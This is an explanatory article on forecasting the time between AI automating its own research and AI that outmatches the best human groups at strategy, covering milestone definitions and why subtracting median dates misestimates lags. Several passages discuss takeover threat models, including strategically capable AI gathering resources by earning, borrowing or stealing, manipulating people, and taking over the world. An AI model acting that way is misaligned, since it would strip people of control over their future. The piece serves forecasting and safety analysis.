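# The lag from automated AI research to strategically capable AI, and how to estimate it

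## What is the lag between AI milestones, and why forecast it separately from the dates?

The lag between two milestones in artificial intelligence (AI) is the calendar time between them. One lag that especially matters to AI forecasters begins when AI systems can do AI research without people and ends when AI agents can match or beat the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world, such as running a corporation, an election campaign or a war. Nobody knows how long this lag will be, so it has its own probability distribution. Estimates range from a few months to many years.

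A capability milestone is a defined level of ability, and its date is the day an AI system first reaches that level. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time until their median forecast date (the date they think is as likely to be too early as too late).

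Forecasters who agree on when AI research will be automated can still disagree about how soon strategically capable AI will follow. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to take over AI research completely in January 2028, but one expects strategically capable AI in April 2028 and the other in January 2038. A survey that asked only about automated research would not reveal this disagreement. Under the first forecast, governments would have much the same laws and safety techniques when strategically capable AI arrived as they had three months earlier, while under the second they would have lived with automated researchers for a decade.

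Real disagreements look much like this one. Cotra expects that about a year after AI starts contributing more to AI research than human researchers do, there will be AI that does the research better with no humans involved. Cotra also expects that the resulting systems could learn unfamiliar skills from far less data than today's systems need. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that full automation of AI research is plausible but denies that it is enough for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

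The date and the interval also depend on different evidence, and a forecaster can move them in opposite directions. Eli Lifland did this when he and others published the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a numerical model of AI progress. He moved the model's median timeline from late 2030 to mid-2032 because he suspected undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. But he shortened the interval from automated coding to superintelligence, putting the chance that it lasts under three years at 60% rather than the model's 43%, largely because the model left out automated chip production and wider economic automation.

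The lag and the dates are still related. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the easier human-level AI is to develop, the sooner it tends to arrive and the shorter the final stretch of progress towards it tends to be.

### What AI research consists of

AI research is a cycle. Researchers form an idea for improving a system, design an experiment to test it, write the code, run the experiment on large clusters of chips, and use the result to decide what to try next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, divides this work by the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists propose hypotheses, choose among ideas and allocate computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and build datasets. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*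 (2026) lists over sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run and restoring it when it goes wrong. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

People disagree about how much of this needs real invention. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, holds that the field mostly advances when people take a system that works, enlarge it, see what breaks and find an engineering fix. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, are rare. On this view, AI could automate most of its own development without being very creative, though progress would be slower than if it had good new ideas. In *Import AI 455*, Clark estimated a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 there will be AI that could plausibly build its own successor unaided.

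Automation comes in degrees. Companies already use AI to write code, filter training data and grade other models' answers, and one participant at the 2025 workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made alone. At full automation, AI systems would drive the entire process. The workforce would also grow enormously, because companies could copy the software. Cotra speaks of millions of researchers in place of today's thousands. But copying software does not add computing power (compute), so a million automated researchers would still have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

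### The basic terms

Forecasters need a common unit for progress that comes partly from more chips and partly from better methods. Effective compute serves this purpose:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency here covers better algorithms and, in some definitions, better data. If a company trains its next model with three times the physical compute and methods four times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold. In Davidson's illustration, one arithmetic operation spent on training with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Separating software from physical compute matters for the lag because automated researchers could improve software within weeks, whereas new chip factories take years to build. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is about the possibility of a rapid rise in capability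 from software improvements alone.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled human would need. That time is a measure of the task's difficulty, and the AI may finish much sooner. According to Clark, the horizon on METR's tasks was about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022 and about 40 minutes for the best model of 2024. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came two and a half months later. The twelve-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

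An AI that can finish a week of well-specified programming may still be unable to tell which of five projects is most worth a week's work. This skill is called research taste: choosing good directions and experiments, and drawing the right lessons from them. Taste becomes more valuable as coding gets faster, because a company that can write any experiment in minutes but has chips to run only a few gains most from choosing better ones. Taste is also hard to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November 2026, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

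Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the people doing research or coding. Progress acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did at the historical rate. Labour uplift can be large while progress acceleration stays small. If an engineer spends half of a ten-hour job on coding, and AI makes coding four times as fast, the job takes 6.25 hours and the engineer is 1.6 times as productive. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Capabilities progress may speed up by less than 1.6 times, because the supply of chips still limits experiments.

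Published figures vary as this arithmetic would suggest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day for the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In an internal survey that April, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at four times on average. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo weighed that survey against other evidence in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and settled on a coding uplift of two. He also cited a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Using the eightfold figure as a measure of progress acceleration would make the forecast lag far shorter than the evidence supports.

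Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff means a short lag, at least for research ability. But writers define the start and end of takeoff differently, so two "three-year takeoffs" may not cover the same range of progress.

### What depends on its length

A short lag would leave little warning before strategically capable AI arrives. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside the company. If the lag is a matter of months, outsiders might learn of both milestones at nearly the same time. The first milestone can serve as a warning if the lag lasts years, provided somebody reports it.

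The length of the lag also affects how much safety work can happen between the milestones. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra about it, every major AI company plans to use powerful AI to work out how to make AI safe. That plan depends on a period when AI is capable enough to help but not yet so dangerous that its help is useless. Even a short period could allow a lot of work, since a million automated researchers would do 250,000 years of labour in three months. But people would still have only three months to decide which results to trust, and companies in a race would have reason to use much of that labour to make their systems more capable rather than safer.

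Trust is a problem because each generation of AI would help to train the next. Clark calculates that if a technique for keeping AI to its intended goals is 99.9% accurate in each generation, and the errors compound, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. Real errors may not compound this regularly, and researchers might catch and correct them. But correction takes time, and if the lag is short, many generations would pass in very little time.

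Legislatures and regulators are slower still, commonly needing a year or more to agree on rules. A government that waits for clear evidence of automated research before it starts drafting would not have rules ready before a three-month lag ended. Toner and colleagues note that policy could have time to respond if AI systems that excel at AI research need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, before they can do well in other fields. The case for preparing early therefore depends heavily on the probability of a short lag, even for someone whose best guess is a long one.

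### How the question arose

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that machines smarter than humans would cause an "intelligence explosion", since designing better machines is itself an intellectual task. The argument stayed qualitative for decades. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff on the grounds that a system could get very large returns from using its intelligence to improve itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called it fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or longer.

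Paul Christiano argued the other side in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He claimed that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming the economy. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a "slow" takeoff, though growth would still be far faster than any on record. Much of the dispute was about how gradually the world would change on the way to powerful AI, and neither side had data that could settle it. Christiano has since become much more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks very rapid progress is close and an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and that he wants a pause.

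Forecasters began to put numbers on the lag in 2023. Davidson's model gave a median of about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that the further step to superintelligence would take less than a year. In April 2025 the scenario *AI 2027* depicted progress from automated coding to superintelligence within a year (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). The AI Futures Model followed in December 2025, and its simulations ranged from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until more compute arrives. Building such models requires stating assumptions that the earlier essays could leave vague, but many of the inputs are still guesses, and Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model less on takeoff than on dates.

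As of December 2026, the start of the interval looks close. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as the historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. There is no such agreement about how long strategic capability would take to follow.

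## Where does the interval start, and where does it end?

Some of the disagreement about the lag comes from how people define its two ends. "AI that can do AI research without people" could mean a system that can barely keep research going on its own, or one so good that human researchers would only slow it down. Those systems could arrive years apart. The end of the interval is even less settled. It could be when AI matches the best human experts, runs factories without people, or outdoes the best human strategists, and these could happen at quite different times.

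### When does AI research stop needing people?

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a test for any sector of the economy, which is to estimate how far output would fall if everyone in the sector stopped working. In every major sector, output would always have fallen by 100%. Farmers have far more machinery than they had a thousand years ago, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand idle and people would starve, as their ancestors would have.

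Cotra suggests on Planned Obsolescence that yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers lost their machines and went back to medieval methods. The losses from removing people and from removing machines can add up to more than 100% because each makes the other more productive.

Cotra uses the test to define three milestones. Adequacy is the first point at which machines can produce anything at all without people. Parity is the first point at which a sector would lose more by giving up its AIs than by giving up its people. Supremacy is the first point at which output would rise if the people left. If A is what AI produces alone, H is what people produce alone, and B is what both produce together, the conditions are:

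| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | A > 0 |
| Parity | A > H |
| Supremacy | A > B |

In an invented example, an AI company makes 100 units of progress a month with people and AI together, 40 with people alone and 45 with AI alone. It has passed parity, because losing the AIs would reduce its monthly progress by 60 units and losing the people would reduce it by only 55. But it still depends heavily on its people, who are probably better than AI at several important parts of the work.

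Cotra's earlier definition of "full automation" was stricter. It required that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. In the example, AI alone would have to produce more than 75 units. Cotra calls the 25% figure arbitrary, and other forecasters have chosen different ones. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), on software engineering (SWE), by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets the limit at about 5%. Greenblatt gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and his version of full automation about 26%, so the stricter threshold lowered his forecast only slightly.

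Greenblatt also defines parity more precisely. He compares losing all the people with going back to the AI of 2020, and he defines "people" as everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research. Without a fixed comparison like this, it would be hard to say what human researchers could do alone, since so few now work without AI.

AI research could pass adequacy without anyone noticing. In April 2026 Cotra thought that a company staffed only by AI agents would get catastrophically stuck within weeks, but she was not sure, because agents could already run for long periods, direct other agents and leave notes for each other. Tens of thousands of them writing terrible code might move the field forward a little over several years. To find out, a company would have to hand its research over to the agents and wait, and no company would do that with a system that might barely work. A lag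 measured from adequacy would therefore have no observable starting date.

Supremacy has the opposite problem of coming very late. In Cotra's chess example, a human paired with a computer can still draw against another computer by accepting every move the machine suggests, but the human adds nothing. AI could speed up research enormously long before human researchers stopped adding anything, and a lag measured from supremacy would leave out that whole period. Parity falls between these extremes. Companies won't test for it by firing their researchers, but managers can at least say whether losing the researchers or losing the AI would hurt more.

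The AI Futures Project divides the same interval by type of work. Its Automated Coder (AC) milestone is in effect parity for coding alone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says a company has an AC when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's numerical model uses a more exact definition, under which the AC must do today's coding as productively as human coders who have no AI, using no more than 5% of the company's compute. The compute limit matters because a system that needed all the company's chips would leave none for experiments.

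People at a company with an AC might still decide what to code. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) takes over that decision too. In the model, a SAR must qualify as an AC and have research taste as good as that of a company whose researchers were all as skilled as its best one. Lifland and colleagues say more simply that the company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. This is harder to reach than parity because the AI has to beat a stronger human team. It also differs from supremacy, since a company with a SAR might gain something by keeping its people.

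The definitions have also changed. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) required a SAR to work 30 times as fast as the best human researcher and to run in 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. Under the current definition, a SAR only has to match the productivity of the best researchers, so it would arrive sooner in the same course of events. *Takeoff Forecast* also gave a 15% chance that the first AI to pass its coding milestone would already be a SAR, which would make the interval between those milestones zero.

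AI companies also use markers that don't involve removing people. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, has a threshold that is met when capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded in November that Anthropic appears to have crossed it. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security) reports that OpenAI says it has an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company could reach both markers while human researchers still made every important decision,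 so neither shows that research can continue without people.

### Endpoints that cover many skills

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is probably the best-known name for a later milestone, but people use the term too loosely for it to mark the end of a lag. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met this definition. Cotra recounts on Planned Obsolescence that she and others disagreed. Informed people can't measure an interval that ends with AGI if they can't agree whether AGI has already arrived.

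Greenblatt proposed a more exact term, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines it as AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. Greenblatt had first required the AI to cost half as much as the experts, but changed this because an AI might never be that cheap, however capable it was. Once AI can do everyone's work, wages should fall and the price of compute should rise until employers no longer care much whether they hire people or AI.

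The AI Futures Project only requires TED-AI to be at least as good as the top experts. In its model, a TED-AI with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It wouldn't have to do all of these jobs at once, because there might not be enough chips. Redwood Research's Greenblatt suspects this requirement is weaker than the AI Futures Project intended. He would also require that an employer prefer the AI to the top human expert in every reasonably important field of research, excluding physical work.

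Defining superintelligence (ASI) requires a measure of how far AI exceeds people. The AI Futures Project measures this by the gap between the best human and the median professional, and requires an ASI to be two such gaps above the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks. For AI research alone, it expresses the gap in standard deviations. If a company's top researcher is three standard deviations above its median researcher, a "superintelligent AI researcher" would be six above the top researcher, or nine above the median. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that good. Nobody could confirm the milestone by comparing the AI with a real person, so its date would always depend on extrapolation.

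TED-AI and ASI leave out physical work. Cotra's other three milestones are adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI production, which covers everything that goes into making and running AI, including chips, chip factories, the companies that equip those factories, and power plants. Production adequacy is close to what she calls self-sufficient AI. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could keep increasing their own numbers if every human died. Cotra thinks AI could reach that point soon, while Lee thinks it might never do so.

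Production supremacy is far more demanding. Cotra argues that reaching it would take such a wide range of physical and scientific skills that AI and robots would also win practically any physical contest with an objective result, such as mining ore, launching a rocket or blowing something up. She thinks that by then every country would rely completely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. A lag that ended there would include a long period in which people had already lost the ability to resist.

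Greenblatt's "AI stack + conflict parity" is closer to the strategic endpoint. It covers everything needed to maintain and improve AI and its supply chain, and everything needed to win wars, including mining, construction, robotics, weapons research, strategy, tactics and logistics. As with his other parity milestone, AI has to be worth more than people across all this work combined. It also has to be able to manufacture without people, although Greenblatt allows a short period for converting existing robots and factories. A forecaster who chose this endpoint would therefore have to forecast manufacturing ability as well as strategic skill.

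### Strategic action as the endpoint

benwr, a writer on the forum LessWrong, wanted a milestone for the particular abilities that could cost humanity control of its future. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes "strategically superhuman" agents: AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Among people, benwr expects to find these skills in world-class chief executives, military officers and political leaders.

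benwr lists at least three abilities that this takes today. An agent has to model and predict some broad part of the world, and especially people, both individually and in groups. It needs social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions. And it has to plan and gather resources over years, adjusting its plans as circumstances change. An AI running an election campaign, for example, would have to predict which voters might switch, persuade rival factions to cooperate, and build up money and staff for two years without falling apart when a scandal ruined the original plan. A brilliant forecaster of elections that couldn't hold a coalition together would not qualify.

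benwr claims that AI agents will pose existential risks no sooner than they match humans at strategy, and that the risks will probably follow soon after. If so, the lag should end when AI first matches the best human groups. Waiting until AI clearly beats them would be waiting too long.

An AI that was better than the best humans at everything would also be strategically superhuman, by definition. The reverse doesn't hold, because general superintelligence also requires many abilities that are irrelevant to strategy, and some of those may be harder for AI to acquire. benwr's example is an AI that is bad at physically solving Rubik's Cubes. It could still pay or persuade people to solve any cubes it needed solved. If a milestone requires many skills, its date is the date of the slowest one:

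date of AI that is best at everything = latest of the dates for each separate skill

Strategic superiority can't come later than this date, and could come much earlier. Greenblatt similarly noted that TED-AI might require considerably more capability than automating AI research does, because developers would have to fix every weakness AI has relative to people, including poor vision. An AI with poor vision might still be very good at running a political party.

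The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode discusses an endpoint that requires strategic skill along with skill at every other job. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, described an AI that could start any job and do it better than any human, whether that meant improving chip manufacturing at TSMC, editing his videos or outmanoeuvring Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics. Greenblatt called this the "beats all humans on the job" milestone and placed it later than full automation of AI research. Outmanoeuvring Johnson is a good test of strategic capability, but requiring the same AI to beat everyone at chip manufacturing as well can only make the estimated date later.

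It is less certain whether strategic capability or TED-AI would come first. TED-AI has to match individual experts at tasks they could do remotely, whereas a strategically capable agent has to match whole groups acting in the world. A TED-AI might write better legal briefs, speeches and budgets than any expert and still lose to a well-run campaign, perhaps because its copies coordinated badly or because voters and donors refused to deal with it. Or AI might become strategically capable first, while still worse than top experts at some specialised tasks that it could pay people to do.

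AI could also automate its own research without becoming strategically capable. benwr points out that in a very fast research cycle, AI would have to learn about people with almost no live interaction with them. benwr finds it implausible that this would keep AI below superhuman strategy, but the definitions allow it.

### Hard cases for the strategic definition

benwr admits that "strategically superhuman" is as vague as other milestones, and readers of the post found cases where it was unclear how to apply it. One reader imagined building a small agent on a laptop, with no safeguards and very little money. The agent would achieve almost nothing, and humanity would obviously not have lost control. benwr replied that strategic action depends on circumstances, so the agent would count as strategically superhuman only if it had the resources to rival the most capable human groups. By the same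 reasoning, an AI sealed inside a perfect simulation would have no strategic power at all, however clever it was. The reader was still unconvinced, saying that even the most capable human groups aren't very powerful without resources, though an AI with superior strategy and $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage".

The exchange shows that a forecaster could be predicting either when an AI gains the capability or when it gains the power. An AI has the capability if it would match the best human groups after starting with the same money, staff, legal powers and time. It has the power once it holds enough resources to match them. If a company kept a capable model in its laboratory for a year before anyone gave it a budget, the lag to power would be a year longer than the lag to capability. benwr's definition is closer to power. Capability is the better endpoint for measuring progress in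 AI because it doesn't depend on how much money and authority people choose to give the AI.

The gap might also be short, since gathering resources is one of benwr's three abilities. A merely competent agent running on a laptop would stay there, but a sufficiently capable one might earn, borrow or steal the resources of a large organisation. Limiting an agent's resources is therefore a weaker safeguard against the most capable agents, which matter most.

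AI also helps the humans on the other side of the comparison. A political party with excellent AI advisers is harder to beat, so one reader objected that the standard might keep rising and AI might never pass it, however powerful AI became. benwr accepted that the standard could move, as it always has, for instance when crowdfunding let people coordinate in new ways. But benwr doubted that people could stay ahead, because AI systems could copy most of the improvements, except changes to humans themselves, such as brain–computer interfaces or genetic enhancement.

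Greenblatt's definition of TED-AI avoids the problem by comparing AI with experts who have only the AI systems available by January 2023. Otherwise, he notes, an expert might defer to an AI on everything, and the AI would be compared with itself. For strategy, a fixed standard like this shows when AI has become as capable as the best groups of the recent past, while a moving standard shows whether an AI acting for itself could beat the people of its own time, who would have AI help too. Another reader expected strategic agents to have only a limited advantage at first because of that help. The date under a moving standard would be much harder to forecast from trends in capability, because it would also depend on who had access to good AI and whether they could trust it.

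An AI that is strong in strategy but weak in manual work passes benwr's test but fails Greenblatt's. It could run a mining company, but only through human managers and miners. Its power would last only as long as people kept working for it, and a government that found out in time might stop them. benwr nevertheless thinks humans would by then be "more like pawns than players", and would probably lose the resources they need to survive once machines could replace their labour. Whether benwr is right depends on how well people could recognise such an AI and refuse to cooperate with it, which depends partly on whether they or the AI would be better at persuasion and building coalitions.

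### One course of events, many lags

Choosing different milestones can change the lag even when everyone agrees about what happens. Imagine a world that reaches an Automated Coder in January 2030, research parity in July 2030, strategically capable AI in January 2031, a Superhuman AI Researcher in April 2031, TED-AI in January 2032 and parity in AI production in January 2035. These dates are invented and are not a forecast. They give the following lags, in months:

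| Lag starts at | Ends at strategically capable AI | Ends at TED-AI | Ends at production parity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Automated Coder | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| Research parity | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | −3 | 9 | 45 |

Two forecasters could describe this world accurately, one giving a lag of five years and the other six months, because they define the lag differently. It would be a mistake to average their figures or to treat the difference between them as a measure of uncertainty about AI progress.

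The lag from SAR to strategically capable AI can be negative because an AI can be either one without being the other. A company might train agents directly on negotiation and management, which are commercially valuable, before any AI could choose experiments as well as the world's best researchers. The lag from AC to SAR can't be negative, because every SAR is also an AC. Cost aside, TED-AI shouldn't arrive before AI can automate AI research either, because AI research is a cognitive task that people can do remotely. But the definitions don't guarantee that automated research will come before strategic capability, and if it came second, governments waiting for it as their warning would be too late.

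## How is a lag calculated from two uncertain dates?

Forecasters usually publish a separate date for each milestone, so the obvious way to find the lag is to subtract one date from the other. If A is the date of the first milestone and B the date of the second, the lag is

L = B − A

This is true in every possible future, but nobody knows A or B yet, and most forecasters summarise each with a median. Subtracting the medians doesn't generally give the median of L, and for AI milestones the result is usually too long.

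### Why medians don't subtract

Suppose A will take 2, 4 or 9 years from today, and L will take another 0.5, 1 or 6 years. The three values are equally likely in each case. Suppose also that A and L are independent, so that knowing how long A took would tell a forecaster nothing about L. The median of A is 4 years and the median of L is 1 year. B is the sum of the two, and it has nine equally likely values:

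| | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A = 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 8 |
| A = 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 10 |
| A = 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 15 |

Four of these values are below 8 and four are above it, so the median of B is 8 years. Subtracting the two median dates gives a lag of 8 − 4 = 4 years, four times the true median lag.

The error comes from the long delays. A is long (9 years) in a third of futures and L is long (6 years) in a third, so neither median is a long delay. But five of the nine futures contain at least one long delay, so the median of B includes one.

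Distributions like these, with a few values far above the median, are skewed to the right. Forecasts of AI milestones tend to have this shape because a milestone can't arrive before today, but many different obstacles could delay it for decades. In the forecast he published with the AI Futures Project in December 2025, Lifland put his 10th percentile at mid-2027, his median at mid-2032 and his 90th percentile at 2085. His 10th percentile is therefore five years before his median, while his 90th is more than fifty years after it. Redwood Research's Greenblatt says his own timelines are much longer because so many separate factors might turn out slow. He would therefore bring his dates forward just from learning that one of those factors had gone as he expected.

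Smoother distributions give the same error. Suppose the wait for the first milestone averages three years, the wait from the first to the second also averages three years, and the chance of arrival during each wait is the same every month. The median lag is then 2.1 years, but the median dates are 3.0 years apart, so subtracting them overstates the median lag by about 40%.

If both waits had symmetric distributions and were independent, their medians would add exactly. *Use of the median in Physics and Astronomy* (2008) proves this and notes that medians generally don't add when the distributions are skewed. *Optimal estimates for short horizon travel time prediction in urban areas* (2015) gives an example in which three medians of 5, 7 and 8 add up to 20 while the median total is 24. It also gives the usual rule that, for independent, identically distributed waits that are skewed to the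 right, the median of the total is at least as large as the sum of the medians.

The rule has exceptions. Suppose the wait until the first date and the lag between the two dates are independent, and each lasts one year with probability 45%, two years with probability 50% and thirty years with probability 5%. Each has a median of two years. Their total is three years or less 65% of the time, and its median is three years, so the median dates are only one year apart. Subtracting the median dates therefore understates the median lag by a year, even though both waits have a long right tail. A forecaster can't correct for skew by simply shortening every difference between medians.

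### The effect of dependence

The error disappears if A and L keep the same values but are paired in order instead of being independent, so that a short wait for A always comes with a short lag: 2 with 0.5, 4 with 1, and 9 with 6. B is then 2.5, 5 or 15 years, with a median of 5. The medians of A and B are one year apart, which equals the median lag, even though both waits are as skewed as before.

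This works for any pair of waits that rise together perfectly. *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform of the sum* (2025), a paper on the mathematics of risk, sets out the general result that each quantile of the sum equals the sum of the matching quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a given chance of falling below, and the median is the 50% quantile. Long delays in the two waits now occur in the same futures, so the futures with a long delay don't make up a majority.

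The values can also be paired in reverse, so that an early A comes with a long lag: 2 with 6, 4 with 1, and 9 with 0.5. The totals are 8, 5 and 9.5 years, with a median of 8.

| How A and L are related | Median of A | Median of B | Difference | Median lag | Median lag if A takes 2 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Early A, short lag | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
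| Early A, long lag | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

The independent and reversed cases have the same median dates and the same median lag. But if the first milestone arrived after two years, a government would have a median of one year to prepare in one case and six years in the other. Dependence therefore matters as much as skew, because it affects both how wrong the subtraction is and how much anyone should revise the lag once they know when A happened.

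Publishing the full distribution of each date wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose A is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2030, and B in 2031 or 2033. If B arrives in 2031 when A arrives in 2028, and in 2033 when A arrives in 2030, the lag is certain to be three years. If those pairings are reversed, the lag is equally likely to be five years or one. Both cases fit the same two date forecasts.

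Users of a model that simulates many futures can avoid the difficulty by calculating B − A within each simulated future and then taking the median of the results. Subtracting the median A date from the median B date instead discards the information about which A and B dates came from the same future.

Changes in median dates can be misleading for the same reason. When the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the project's medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The lag between those rounded dates didn't change, even though Kokotajlo had also adjusted the model to make takeoff slightly faster.

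### Greenblatt's 3.5 years and 1.75 years

Greenblatt, unusually, has published both kinds of figure. In his spring 2026 forecast for Redwood Research, his median dates for research parity and TED-AI were about 3.5 years apart, but he estimated the median time between them at "maybe around 1.75 years". He attributed the difference to skew, much as in the nine-value example, because each milestone might take a very long time and those possibilities accumulate when one delay follows another.

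Skew may not explain all of the difference, because the two figures cover different sets of futures. The 3.5 years comes from medians over every future Greenblatt considers possible, while the 1.75 years applies only if research parity arrives before 2035. Greenblatt thinks early parity tends to come with a short lag, and says he would expect a smaller gap if parity came in mid-2028. Excluding futures where parity comes after 2035 therefore excludes many of the long lags.

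The example with values paired in order shows this effect without skew. The median dates are one year apart, and the median lag is one year. But if A is known to take less than five years, the only possible lags are 0.5 years and 1 year, and the median (taken halfway between them) falls to 0.75 years. Greenblatt gave no median lag without the 2035 condition, so nobody can work out how much of his 1.75-year discrepancy comes from skew and how much from conditioning.

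A positive correlation between A and L therefore brings the difference of medians closer to the overall median lag, but it also makes the lag after an early A shorter than that overall median. Someone who wants to know what would follow research parity in 2028 needs the lag conditional on that date, and would overestimate it by using the difference of medians or the overall median.

Greenblatt gave a similar pair of answers that August, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. He expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031 and AI that beats all humans on the job around 2033, a difference of two or three years. But if he saw AI fully automating AI research, he would expect the later milestone "probably within a year". Subtracting the dates gives a lag at least twice as long as that.

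### Do early dates go with short lags?

Most of the arguments for a positive correlation rely on a common cause. If AI is hard to improve, because good ideas are scarce or experiments are expensive, it will take longer both to automate AI research and to get from there to more capable AI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives this reason and a second one. AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips, or expanding chip production. Software is the quickest to improve and will probably be automated first. A takeoff that starts in 2027 would therefore probably be driven by software improvements, while one that starts in 2045 is more likely to depend on building factories, which is slower.

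Davidson estimated the effect of the common cause in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In his main forecast, he assumed that training human-level AI with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^36 arithmetic operations, and he gave takeoff a 25% chance of lasting less than a year and a 50% chance of lasting less than three. When he lowered the requirement to about 10^31 operations, which would also bring human-level AI much sooner, the chances rose to 40% and 70%.

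The AI Futures Project's model shows a similar pattern. In 17% of all its simulations, improvements in research taste alone would speed up further progress at least as strongly as in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*. The share was 35% among simulations that reached a superhuman coder (a somewhat more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder) in 2027. But this is weak evidence about the real world, because the modellers partly built the correlation in by assuming that if AI gets better at coding quickly, it will probably get better at research taste quickly too.

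Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, isn't sure the correlation is right. Part of him thinks a late takeoff would be extremely fast. By then, companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute, and the first methods to automate AI research would probably use it wastefully. Automated researchers might then find methods a hundred times as efficient and run them immediately on existing chips. If AI research were automated early, with fewer chips available, the same discovery would produce a smaller jump.

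*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes an older argument along these lines, listing ways the supply of compute could jump before AGI arrives. Chip technology might improve suddenly, or investors might provide much more money. Governments might also ban large training runs for some years while companies kept buying chips, and then lift the ban.

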